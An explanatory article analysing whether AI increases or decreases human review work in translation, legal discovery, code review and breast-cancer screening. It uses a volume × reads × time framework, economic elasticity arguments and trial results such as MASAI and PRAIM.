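# Does AI reduce or increase the demand for human review work?

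## What is review work, and how can demand for it be measured?

Review work is the time people spend checking, correcting or approving something that another person or a machine has produced or judged. Examples include a senior translator checking a colleague's draft and a programmer approving a colleague's change before it goes into a product. Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes many of the translations and much of the code that people check, and it also helps with the checking. AI can halve the time each check takes and still leave reviewers busier if the number of things to check more than doubles.

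Radiology went through a similar change before modern AI, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Whether this led to more or less review work depends on what one counts. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital where radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs because of the change, and the use of imaging per insured American grew by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

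### Production and review

Production means making the item, such as a translation or a piece of code. AI can move a person between production and review without changing their job title. Translators who used to start from a blank page now often correct a machine's draft, which the trade calls post-editing. ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the international standard for the trade, does not cover machine translation followed by post-editing. The British trade body ATC describes a continuing debate over whether post-editing counts as revision or as a first translation.

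Correcting a machine translation is review work under the definition above, because a person is correcting what a machine has produced. So when translators switch from writing translations to correcting them, the hours spent on review rise, even if the total hours of human work fall.

Radiology and law fit the definition less neatly. A radiologist reading a scan that nobody has interpreted is making a diagnosis as much as checking anything, and a lawyer sorting a company's old emails is making a first judgement on each. It still makes sense to count both as review, because the scan or email already exists and the human time goes into examining it. If software has already marked up the scan or scored the email, the radiologist or lawyer is also checking the software's work.

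### How people checked before AI

In ordinary hospital radiology, one radiologist interprets a scan and signs the report. In European breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and a third person, the arbiter, steps in when they disagree, whereas one reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* conditionally recommend double reading over single reading. The two readings need not be independent, though, because British reporting systems let the second reader see the first reader's decision.

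Translations have long had a second reader. Until 1981, a relatively junior translator at the United Nations wrote every draft and a more senior reviser went over it, according to the United Nations' *Interpretation and translation issues referred to in section III* (1998). The ISO standard also requires a second person. It distinguishes a check, in which the translator rereads their own work, from revision, in which someone compares the translation with the original, and review, in which someone reads only the translation. Working translators use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably, according to ISO's *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2019), so a survey that asks how much "review" somebody does may get answers about several different tasks.

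During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Before a company hands them over, lawyers review its documents to select those that answer the demand and withhold those that are privileged, such as confidential legal advice. Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, an American research institute, studied 57 cases at eight very large companies for *Where the Money Goes* (2012). Review typically accounted for 73 per cent of the cost of producing electronic documents. Outside law firms did most of it, though companies had begun to give the first pass to cheaper specialist firms and vendors. A reviewer could get through more than 50 documents an hour, and the highest claims were about 100, or one every 36 seconds.

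*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) defines peer code review as manual inspection of code by developers other than its author, and traces its formal version to the highly structured inspections that Fagan set out in 1976. Software companies now use a lighter form, in which a programmer submits a change (called a "pull request" on many platforms), a colleague comments, the author revises, and the colleague approves. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that at Google at least one other developer must review every change, and that tens of thousands of changes go through each day.

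### Volume, reads and time

Total review hours are the product of three quantities:

H = N × r × t

N is the volume, or the number of items that people or machines produce in a period. The second term, r, is the average number of human checks per item. It is 2 if two people read every item, and below 1 if one person reads only some of them. The last term, t, is the average time a person spends on one check.

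If an office receives 10,000 items a year and one person spends six minutes reading each, the reviews take 1,000 hours. If a tool then cuts the reading time to three minutes, but the volume triples to 30,000 and every item still gets one reading, the office needs 1,500 hours, 50% more than before. If the volume had only doubled, the hours would have stayed the same.

British breast screening illustrates r. The programme does more than 2 million examinations a year, so double reading means more than 4 million readings before any arbitration. The European Commission suggests that each reader do between 3,500 and 11,000 readings a year. At 11,000 each, 4 million readings would occupy about 360 people, and at 3,500 about 1,140. Dropping one of the two readings would halve the number of people needed at any given reading speed.

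The same arithmetic complicates the story of the filmless hospital, because a large rise in volume doesn't show whether reading hours rose or fell unless t is also known. If all American imaging had grown by 60 per cent and every reading had sped up as much as plain X-ray readings did in Vancouver, reading hours would have risen by about a quarter. If every reading had sped up as much as CT readings did, hours would have fallen by about a fifth. Neither result is an estimate of what happened, since the figures come from two countries and different mixes of scans, and the 60 per cent leaves out growth in the number of patients.

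H = N × r × t is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why any of the three terms changes, and the terms affect one another. Cheaper checking can raise the volume people ask for, which economists call rebound. Rising volume can also reduce the number of reads per text when reviewers are scarce. This second effect occurred at the United Nations long before AI. As documents multiplied and translation staff shrank, the organisation turned to "self-revision", in which experienced translators reread their own drafts without a separate reviser. Senior staff still did spot checks, but an internal report of 1997 called self-revision a euphemism for "no revision". The agreed ceiling was 45 per cent of the material, but in the year to March 1998 the actual share was 47.8 per cent at headquarters in New York, 61.8 in Geneva and 64.4 in Vienna, and it had gone above 70 per cent in some services at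 busy times. If each remaining text got one revision, r had fallen from 1 to roughly 0.5 in New York and below 0.4 in the two European offices.

### Five meanings of "demand"

People who say that AI has raised or lowered the demand for review may have any of these in mind:

- the time a person spends on each item;
- coverage, the share of items that at least one person checks;
- the total hours of review;
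- the number of reviewing jobs and what they pay;
- the backlog of items still waiting for a reader.

In the invented office, time per item fell by half and the hours needed rose by half. If the office hires nobody, its 1,000 hours now cover only 20,000 of the 30,000 items, so either coverage drops to two thirds or 10,000 items wait in a queue. In both cases, hours worked stay at 1,000. Hours worked are therefore a poor measure of demand when reviewers are short, because they stay at whatever the staff can supply, while the extra demand appears as a queue or as items that skip review.

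*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split at a mid-sized software firm that had set out to double its programmers' output with AI. The share of code changes that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, but the number of changes more than tripled, so people were reviewing roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Coverage alone would therefore have suggested, wrongly, that AI had reduced the demand for human review. The total hours spent on review probably rose too, but the firm's records don't show how long reviews took. If the average review had become about 58 per cent shorter, total hours would have stayed the same.

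Jobs are a less direct measure of review work than hours, because few reviewers only review. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Software that halved their reading time would free 18 per cent of their working day. Pay can also be out of proportion to time. The United Nations' 2006 rates in Geneva for a thousand words of standard text were 95 dollars for a translator whose work needed revision and 85 dollars for the reviser (United Nations, 2006). Yet staff who later challenged their workload targets before the UN's internal court stated that a page of revision counted as 0.42 of a page of translation (United Nations Dispute Tribunal, *Ovcharenko et al. Kutner et al. v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, 2023). Under the old target of five translated pages a day, a reviser would have had to revise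 about twelve pages.

### What each field records

Radiology has the best public records of staffing and queues. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* covers the shortage of doctors, the growth in imaging and how consultants spend their time. The health service in England aims for no report to take longer than four weeks, and AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reported that nearly one million scan results took over a month.

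How much work gets reviewed is less clear than it should be. *NHS radiology to be reviewed after hospital causes 'significant harm'* (Pickover, 2017) reported that inspectors had found more than 20,000 X-rays at one hospital that no radiologist or suitably trained clinician had reviewed. The hospital had left junior doctors to interpret chest X-rays. The Care Quality Commission, the English regulator, then looked across the country and found that trusts monitored their backlogs in widely different ways and had few national standards to measure themselves against. Figures for the minutes spent on each scan come mostly from separate studies.

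For translation, the United Nations is unusual among employers in having published page targets, the share of work without a reviser and separate rates for checking. Its published data are still incomplete. The Secretariat had supplied the revision workload for only two of the four duty stations, so a delegation had to ask for the figures for all four (United Nations, 2017). The 0.42 is also a norm for setting targets, so it reflects what managers expected of a reviser, and measured times might differ.

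Of all review work, legal review is the easiest to measure in spending and the hardest to measure in jobs. The RAND study could break down spending by task and by who did the work, but it depended on eight companies sharing their records confidentially, and Pace and Zakaras warn that their cases do not represent litigation in general. Hours have to be worked out from bills or assumed reading speeds, neither of which shows how many lawyers in a country do this work for a living.

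Code review produces the fullest automatic log of any review work, with a timestamp on every change, comment and approval. *Modern Code Review* drew on logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google. But the logs don't record how much effort reviewers put in. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists the usual meanings of "review time": the wait for a first response, the span from request to conclusion, and lines reviewed per hour. The first two are mostly waiting, so a change that sits over a weekend and then gets five minutes of attention has a review time of three days.

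Estimates of the actual hours spent on review are scattered. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) gives 3.2 hours a week per developer at Google, 6.4 in open-source projects and between 5.2 and 10 at one other company. The last range is based on how long tasks stayed in the "code review" state in the company's project software, so it may include waiting time. Google's statement that reviews take "thousands of developer-years per year" covers both reviewers' time and the time code authors spend answering comments.

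### AI that produces and AI that checks

Much of the disagreement about AI and review comes from failing to distinguish two kinds of tool. A tool that writes code or translations raises the number of drafts to review (N) because drafts become easier to produce, and it turns some producers into reviewers. It can also raise the review time per draft (t) if the drafts are longer or harder to follow. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median code change grew from 35 to 61 lines as AI took over the writing. These changes increase review hours unless people respond by reading less.

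A tool that checks affects the other two terms. It can shorten a reading by pointing to the suspicious part of a scan, or remove a reading by clearing items that no person then sees. But it may not save time, because someone has to decide whether the tool's own comments are right, which is also review work, and rules may still require human readings whatever the software can do. The European Commission suggests using AI to support two human readers of a mammogram and suggests against using it with only one, though it rates the certainty of the evidence behind both recommendations as very low. Where a screening programme follows that advice, r stays at 2, and AI can save time only by making each reading or the arbitration quicker.

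Companies often adopt both kinds of tool together. In the same software company, the share of changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The extra volume came largely with the writing tool and added to the work of review, while the AI reviewer took over part of the reading, so the change in human review there is the net result of both effects.

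## What does economics predict when AI makes the work cheaper?

A tool that writes drafts and a tool that speeds up checking both lower the cost of a finished, checked item. People usually want more of something when it gets cheaper, and each extra item may need a reader. How many more they want depends on the elasticity of demand, written ε: the percentage by which the quantity wanted rises when the price falls by one per cent. If ε is the same at every price, and buyers pay what an item costs to make and check, the volume is

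N = K × c^(−ε)

Here c is the cost of one item and K is a constant for the size of the market. At ε = 0, people want the same number of items whatever they cost. At ε = 1, halving the cost doubles that number, so total spending stays the same.

### Cheaper production

The cost of an item has two parts, c = p + r × t × w, where p is the cost of producing it, w is a reviewer's hourly wage, and r and t are, as before, the reads per item and the time per read. Suppose AI cuts p and reviewers carry on exactly as they did. Hours of review are N × r × t, and r × t hasn't changed, so hours grow in step with volume:

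new H ÷ old H = (old c ÷ new c)^ε

Suppose a translation agency spends 90 dollars drafting a document and 10 dollars checking it. Its customers respond weakly to price, with a price elasticity of demand (ε) of 0.5. A machine cuts the drafting cost to 9 dollars. The document now costs 19 dollars instead of 100, and both volume and review hours grow by a factor of (100 ÷ 19)^0.5, or 2.29.

This growth has a limit because the price cannot fall below the cost of checking. Even if drafting became free, each document would still cost 10 dollars, so review hours could rise to at most (100 ÷ 10)^0.5, or 3.16, times the old level. The limit is higher when checking makes up a smaller share of the original cost.

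Review hours can more than double in this example while total human work falls sharply. If people did all the drafting before and the 9 dollars now pays only for computing, the agency's labour bill falls by 77 per cent. Review also grows from 10 to 53 per cent of the cost of a document, which gives the agency a much stronger reason to economise on it. If reviewers become scarce and their wage doubles, a document costs 29 dollars and review hours rise to only 1.86 times their original level, so part of the extra demand raises pay instead of hours.

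### Faster reading

Now suppose that reading is the whole cost, c = r × t × w, and AI cuts the time per read by a fraction g. The cost falls to (1 − g) of its old level and the volume rises by (1 − g)^(−ε), but each item takes only (1 − g) of the time it used to. Multiplying the volume by the time gives

new H ÷ old H = (1 − g)^(1 − ε)

The table compares the imaginary agency with an office whose only cost is reading, which becomes 44 per cent faster. All figures are multiples of the old review hours.

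| Elasticity ε | Drafting falls from 90 to 9 | Ceiling if drafting is free | Reading 44 per cent faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 3.16 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 12.07 | 31.62 | 1.34 |

At ε = 0.5 the faster readers save 25 per cent of their hours, not 44, because the rebound in volume offsets the rest. When ε exceeds 1, the growth in volume exceeds the saving and hours rise, which is the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more efficiently would increase the amount burned. Autor draws the parallel with work in general in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), though his footnote refers to efficiency in mining coal, whereas Jevons wrote about efficiency in using it.

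The Jevons argument predicts more work for reviewers only if reading is most of the cost, a condition that people who cite it often skip. A scan, for example, also needs a scanner and someone to operate it. If reading accounts for a share s of the cost, a small saving in reading time raises total hours only when the elasticity of demand, ε, exceeds 1 ÷ s. With reading at a tenth of the cost, a 44 per cent saving would need an elasticity of about 13 to leave hours unchanged. When production becomes cheaper instead, any elasticity above zero will raise review hours, so long as people keep checking each item as they did before.

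### How far demand can stretch

Elasticity also changes as a market matures. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimated it for American cotton, steel and cars. In his model, competition passes every productivity gain on to buyers, so a one per cent gain changes employment by ε − 1 per cent. This is the formula for faster reading applied to a small change. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and the mills took on more workers.

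Demand later became much less responsive to price. Bessen roughly estimates that the price elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for part of that loss.

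Bessen's explanation is that buyers have many uses for a product and value them differently. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but they buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. When most uses are still too expensive, a price cut makes many more of them worth paying for. Once people have met most of their wants, a further cut adds hardly any.

On this account, a hospital with a month's queue of unread scans is like the cotton market in 1810, when demand had plenty of room to grow. A screening programme that already invites every eligible woman is closer to the cotton market in 1995, when most demand had been met. The comparison is loose, because patients in a public health service don't pay for their scans. They get a shorter wait instead of a lower price, and doctors may order more scans when results come back sooner. Bessen also warns that AI markets will not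 necessarily follow the pattern of the three manufacturing industries he studied.

Bessen also assumes that machines take over only part of a job. If they take over all of it, r falls to zero and no amount of demand can bring the hours back. Full automation was rare in the past. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. He expected partial automation to remain the norm for ten or twenty years from 2019 because AI at the time failed badly at many human tasks, but that reason is now much weaker.

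### Which human tasks gain value

Autor argues that work survives because automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable. He illustrates this with Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the cheap seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When any failed step ruins the product, improving the last step, which is often review, is worth much more once the other steps are reliable.

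Bank tellers are Autor's main example, taken from Bessen's earlier work. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but branches became cheaper to run and the number of urban branches grew by more than 40 per cent. Teller employment rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, so cash machines were not the only cause of the growth, and Autor says the case should not serve as a general rule.

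He adds that higher demand for a task raises its wage less when many other people can do it. If translators who lose drafting work can all turn to correcting machine output, the hours of correction may rise sharply while the hourly rate stays flat.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish between the tasks that machines take from people (displacement) and the new tasks that technology creates for people (reinstatement). In their framework, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but they need not arrive as fast as old ones disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades partly to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement. For a translator, correcting a machine's draft is a new task, but it may replace the larger task of writing the draft.

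In *Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision into prediction, which fills in missing information from existing data, and judgement, which weighs how good or bad each outcome would be. Machines have made prediction cheaper, so the amount of review work left to people may depend on how much of it is judgement. In one of their examples, software from Kira Systems scans contracts and picks out relevant clauses, while lawyers still decide what to do about them. Workers whose core skill is prediction lose, and workers who use predictions to make decisions may gain.

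Review work includes both prediction and judgement. Deciding whether an email is relevant to a lawsuit, or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, is largely prediction. Deciding whether to recall a patient on weak evidence takes judgement about the harm of a missed cancer and of a false alarm. A firm can automate that decision too if it can specify in advance what to do for each prediction, which is easiest for yes-or-no decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the same three economists showed that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement less valuable, and that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

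### Verification as the scarce resource

The most ambitious case for growing demand comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, and their argument concerns AI that carries out long pieces of work on its own. They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

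cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. It ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens feedback time because an expert can foresee problems that a novice would discover only later.

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a worker, and it verifies the result when checking costs less than the most it will pay for safety. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that meet both conditions the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into the "runaway risk zone", where firms deploy the output anyway and pass much of the risk to others. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks enter one zone or the other, and how many of them are safe depends on how much work people can check.

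Catalini and colleagues expect this capacity to shrink as well. People learn to check by doing the work, and AI takes the junior jobs in which they would have learned. In their simplest equation, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the time people spend on practical work and simulated practice. If practical work halves and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves, and at a given wage the cost of verification doubles. They cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and others that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16 per cent relative to others. This fits the claim that AI takes junior jobs, but it doesn't measure whether anyone's ability to check has declined.

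The model relies on several assumptions more heavily than the evidence justifies, and one of them is close to a definition. When a form of checking becomes measurable, as when a program can test code automatically, the model reclassifies it as execution. The "verification" category therefore contains only the checking that machines can't yet do, and we can't infer much from its scarcity about how much of today's review work will stay there.

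The model's cost of verification also differs from the cost of reading. A radiologist can read a mammogram quickly, even though a missed cancer may take years to be discovered. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and write that the client pays an expert to take responsibility, not for "inspection minutes". If verification is scarce in their sense, a few well-paid people could sign for enormous volumes of work with very few hours of review.

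The model's predictions also conflict depending on how it treats pay. The core model holds the wage fixed, so verification costs more as experience declines. In an extension, wages rise faster than experience does, so more experienced reviewers cost more per check. Taken literally, that equation makes verification cheaper as experience declines. The two results could be reconciled if scarcity pushed up every reviewer's wage over time, but Catalini and colleagues take wages as given and don't derive that step.

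Review can become scarcer and more expensive without people spending more hours on it. Those who predict this scarcity also expect reviewers to resort to sampling and triage because they can't keep pace with AI output, which would reduce the average number of reads per item. Firms will buy expert checks mainly where failure costs them money, as in health care and finance, so liability law may affect the demand for reviewers more than the price of AI does.

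### If machines do the checking too

The main objection to any forecast of rising review work is that AI will reduce r and t along with p. In the imaginary agency, suppose the cost of drafting still falls from 90 dollars to 9, but the human time spent checking each document also halves. The document now costs 14 dollars, volume rises to 2.67 times its old level and review hours rise by a third. In this market, at this elasticity, r × t would have to fall by about 65 per cent to bring review hours back to their old level, and by more than that to reduce them further. If elasticity were higher, r × t would have to fall by more to offset the growth in volume.

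In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps that must all be completed, so extra output at one step can't make up for a shortage at another. Economists call this a Leontief structure, and in it the slowest step limits output. Checking could be that step, as it was for the office whose staff could read only 20,000 of its 30,000 items.

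But a firm can rearrange the steps. A data scientist might use AI to fetch data, analyse it and write a report, checking the output each time. Or the AI could do all three steps in a row, and the data scientist could check only the report. Demirer and colleagues assume that this final check costs the same however many steps the AI chains together. Firms may even give the AI a step that people do better, because keeping a person there would break the chain and add another check.

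Checking a chain of steps once at the end, rather than after each step, saves human checks only if the steps are reliable enough. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, failures are independent, a human check always catches a failure, and a failed chain starts again from the beginning. A three-step chain then needs an average of 1.37 human checks for each good report, compared with 3.33 if someone checks each step separately. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking at the end takes an average of eight checks, and checking each step takes six.

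Demirer and colleagues found that, in real workflows, people are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for neighbouring steps. This supports the chaining idea, but the study measured where people use AI, not how many checks they perform. The model also assumes that checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI did only the writing or the analysis as well. A careful reviewer who didn't see the analysis may well want to go back through it, in which case t grows with the length of the chain and some of the saving disappears.

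Catalini and colleagues have a different reply to the objection. Their formula lets firms use AI to check AI at a cost that falls towards zero, but they argue that a checker with the same blind spots as the producer will miss its mistakes. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 code changes, 50 of them faulty. A checker that independently catches 90 per cent of the faults lets 5 through, while one that misses 60 per cent because it makes the same errors as the producer lets 30 through. The strength of the reply depends on the size of this overlap, which they assume is large but do not estimate. They also describe how experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them, which would improve automated checking over time and strengthen the objection.

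AI can therefore cut review hours without letting more errors through only if machine checkers catch the mistakes that machine producers make, people stop rereading what the machine has cleared, and laws and contracts allow them to stop. The product r × t must also fall faster than volume grows.

Hours can fall without any of that, because firms can skip the checks. The agency's price has a floor only while customers insist on a checked translation. Many of the documents that become worth translating at 19 dollars were not worth translating at 100, and for some of those a customer will pay 9 dollars and take the machine's version unchecked. Cheaper production therefore tends to add the items that people are least willing to pay to have checked, and r falls even if every old customer still gets a full review.

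### What the four fields should show

In breast screening, volume depends on how many women a programme invites, so ε should be near zero. Reading hours should fall almost in proportion to the time or the readings that AI saves. If they don't, the likely reason is extra time spent on arbitration or a rule that requires two human readers. Hospital imaging is less predictable. Its use grew after film disappeared, and queues suggest demand is still unmet, but reading is only part of the cost of a scan. Faster reading should shorten the queues first. It would be surprising if AI alone, rather than an ageing population or more scanners, increased total reading hours.

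Legal document review is the closest match to the formula for faster reading, since reading made up 73 per cent of the cost of producing documents in the RAND cases. Software that removes documents from the pile lowers r instead of t, but the algebra is the same. Hours per case should fall unless the number of documents responds strongly to cost, with an elasticity above roughly 1.4. It may not respond that strongly, because the side that requests the documents usually doesn't pay for the reading. Bessen noted that paralegal employment rose during the boom in such software, which would be evidence against this prediction if paralegals did little besides review.

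In translation, AI makes drafting cheaper, so hours of correction should rise while total human hours per word fall. Pay for correction is a separate test. If Autor is right about labour supply, many former drafters will move into correction and hold down the rate, but if verification is scarce, the rate should rise. If people widely published machine translation without correcting it, the forecast of more correction hours would be wrong.

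Human review should increase most at first in software, because AI makes code so much cheaper to write. The software firm that set out to double its output already fits that pattern. Software should also face the strongest pressure to automate review, since checking soon becomes most of the remaining cost. If human review hours per developer are still rising after AI reviewers have become routine, the objection that automation will reduce human review is wrong about software, where it was most likely to be right.

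## How much reading does AI save in breast screening?

Breast screening is where AI has the best chance of producing a clear saving, because the number of scans depends on how many people are invited, not on cost, and European programmes have each scan read twice, so AI could replace the second reading. About 97 per cent of mammograms are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software.

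Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, note that screening volumes are rising as programmes invite a wider range of ages. Health policy drives that growth, though spare reading capacity from AI may make it easier to approve. A programme that cut readings per woman by 44 per cent could screen 79 per cent more women before the total number of readings returned to its old level.

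### One reader for most scans

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial at four Swedish sites that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

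For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to look at the scan before switching on the marks. The program added an extra flag to roughly the top 1 per cent of scans. Radiologists were supposed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them.

Of the scans, 7.2 per cent scored 10. The AI and control groups were almost the same size, but radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, so AI cut readings by 44 per cent. Readings per woman (r) were 1.15 with AI and 2.07 without. The number of consensus meetings, in which two radiologists settle a difficult case together, was similar in both groups (2,023 with AI and 1,958 without). The reading totals match a count in which each meeting adds two readings, so the 44 per cent appears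 to include these meetings.

Hernström and colleagues counted the number of readings that AI saved. The saving in time was probably a little smaller than the saving in readings, because most of the readings that AI removed were second readings of lower-risk scans, which tend to be quick.

The saving would be worth much less if single readers missed more cancers. At screening, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per thousand women. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. The number of interval cancers is a harder test. These are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

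Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. Under the trial's rule, AI counted as no worse if the data ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so AI narrowly passed. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) reported that AI reduced the interval cancer rate, but the confidence interval is also compatible with no reduction.

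Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Most of that gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Including interval cancers, the AI group had about 420 known cancers and the control group about 355, although random assignment should have made the totals similar. Some of the difference is probably due to earlier detection, with similar cancers appearing in the control group at a later round. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, though Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer.

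MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls only about 2 per cent of women. Denmark has since reported a smaller saving from its screening programme, where AI-assisted reading cut readers' workload by 33.5 per cent while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per thousand, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

### Easy scans take less time

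If at least one person reads every scan, dropping second readings can remove at most half of the first-round work, and MASAI came close to that limit. Saving more would mean having no person read some scans. The best data on how much work this would save come from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), compared double reading with and without Vara's software. Two radiologists read every scan in both groups, so the study removed no readings.

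The software tagged scans that looked clearly unsuspicious as normal, and it warned radiologists who were about to pass a scan it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these warnings, which led them to find 204 cancers. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per thousand with AI and 38.3 without it.

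The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the tagged scans and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group contained more easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to correct for this and checked the result in several other ways, but the comparison is still weaker than a randomised one.

The software tagged 56.7 per cent of all scans as normal. Radiologists in the AI group spent a mean of 39 seconds on a tagged scan and 67 seconds on any other. For every 100 scans, one round of reading therefore takes

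56.7 × 39 + 43.3 × 67 = 2,211 + 2,901 = 5,112 seconds

Skipping the tagged scans would remove 57 per cent of the readings but only 43 per cent of the reading time (2,211 of 5,112 seconds). The scans a machine can clear most safely are also the ones people read fastest, so counting readings overstates the time saved.

In PRAIM, reading time was 67 seconds for one kind of scan and 39 for another, both read with AI. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) mistakenly describe this difference as a fall in reading time in their systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues could not time the control group, so nobody knows whether the software made any given scan quicker to read. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, cite an experiment in which radiologists took about the same time either way, 149 seconds with AI support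 and 146 without it.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group. Recalls would have been 15 per cent lower and consensus discussions 19 per cent lower, which would save radiologists further time.

If radiologists had not read the tagged scans, they would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group. The true loss may be larger, because radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among fewer tagged scans, a rate of 2.3 per 10,000 compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The difference may be due to chance, since the numbers are small, or to radiologists keeping the odder-looking scans for their usual software. But people may also look less carefully at a scan labelled normal, in which case careful readers might have found more than 20 cancers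 in the AI group's tagged scans.

### Extra work in arbitration

A simpler way to use AI is to let it replace the second reader on every scan. Britain is testing this in a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). This design halves the number of first-round readings by radiologists. It is uncertain how often the radiologist and the AI will disagree, and another person has to settle each of those cases.

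Sossavi and colleagues collected 13 studies covering about a million scans. The table shows how much some of the designs changed human workload, compared with each programme's usual practice.

| How the programme uses AI | Setting | First-round readings | Cases sent to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides between one reader and two | Sweden (MASAI) | −44% | about 0 |
| AI clears low-risk scans, two people read the rest | Sweden (simulation) | −49% | −28% |
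| AI clears low-risk scans and recalls high-risk ones, one person reads the rest | Turkey (simulation) | −70% | −29% |
| AI replaces the second reader | Sweden (prospective study) | −50% | −21% |
| AI replaces the second reader | Denmark (simulation) | −50% | +38% to +78% |
| AI replaces the second reader | Britain and Hungary (simulation) | −50% | +270% |
| AI replaces the second reader | Australia (simulation) | −50% | +113% to +305% |

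The ranges for Denmark and Australia come from different thresholds for calling a scan suspicious. In Australia, arbitration rose by 5 percentage points at the stricter threshold and by 15 at the looser one, from about 5 per cent of scans to about 20 per cent.

A rise of 15 percentage points in arbitration can cancel the saving, depending on how a programme arbitrates. In Norway, two or three radiologists discuss each disputed case. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, allow one minute for a reading and five minutes for a discussion with an average of 2.5 radiologists, or 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time. On those figures, replacing the second reader with AI saves 100 minutes per 100 women, but 15 extra discussions take about 188 minutes. The programme would break even if arbitration rose by 8 percentage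 points.

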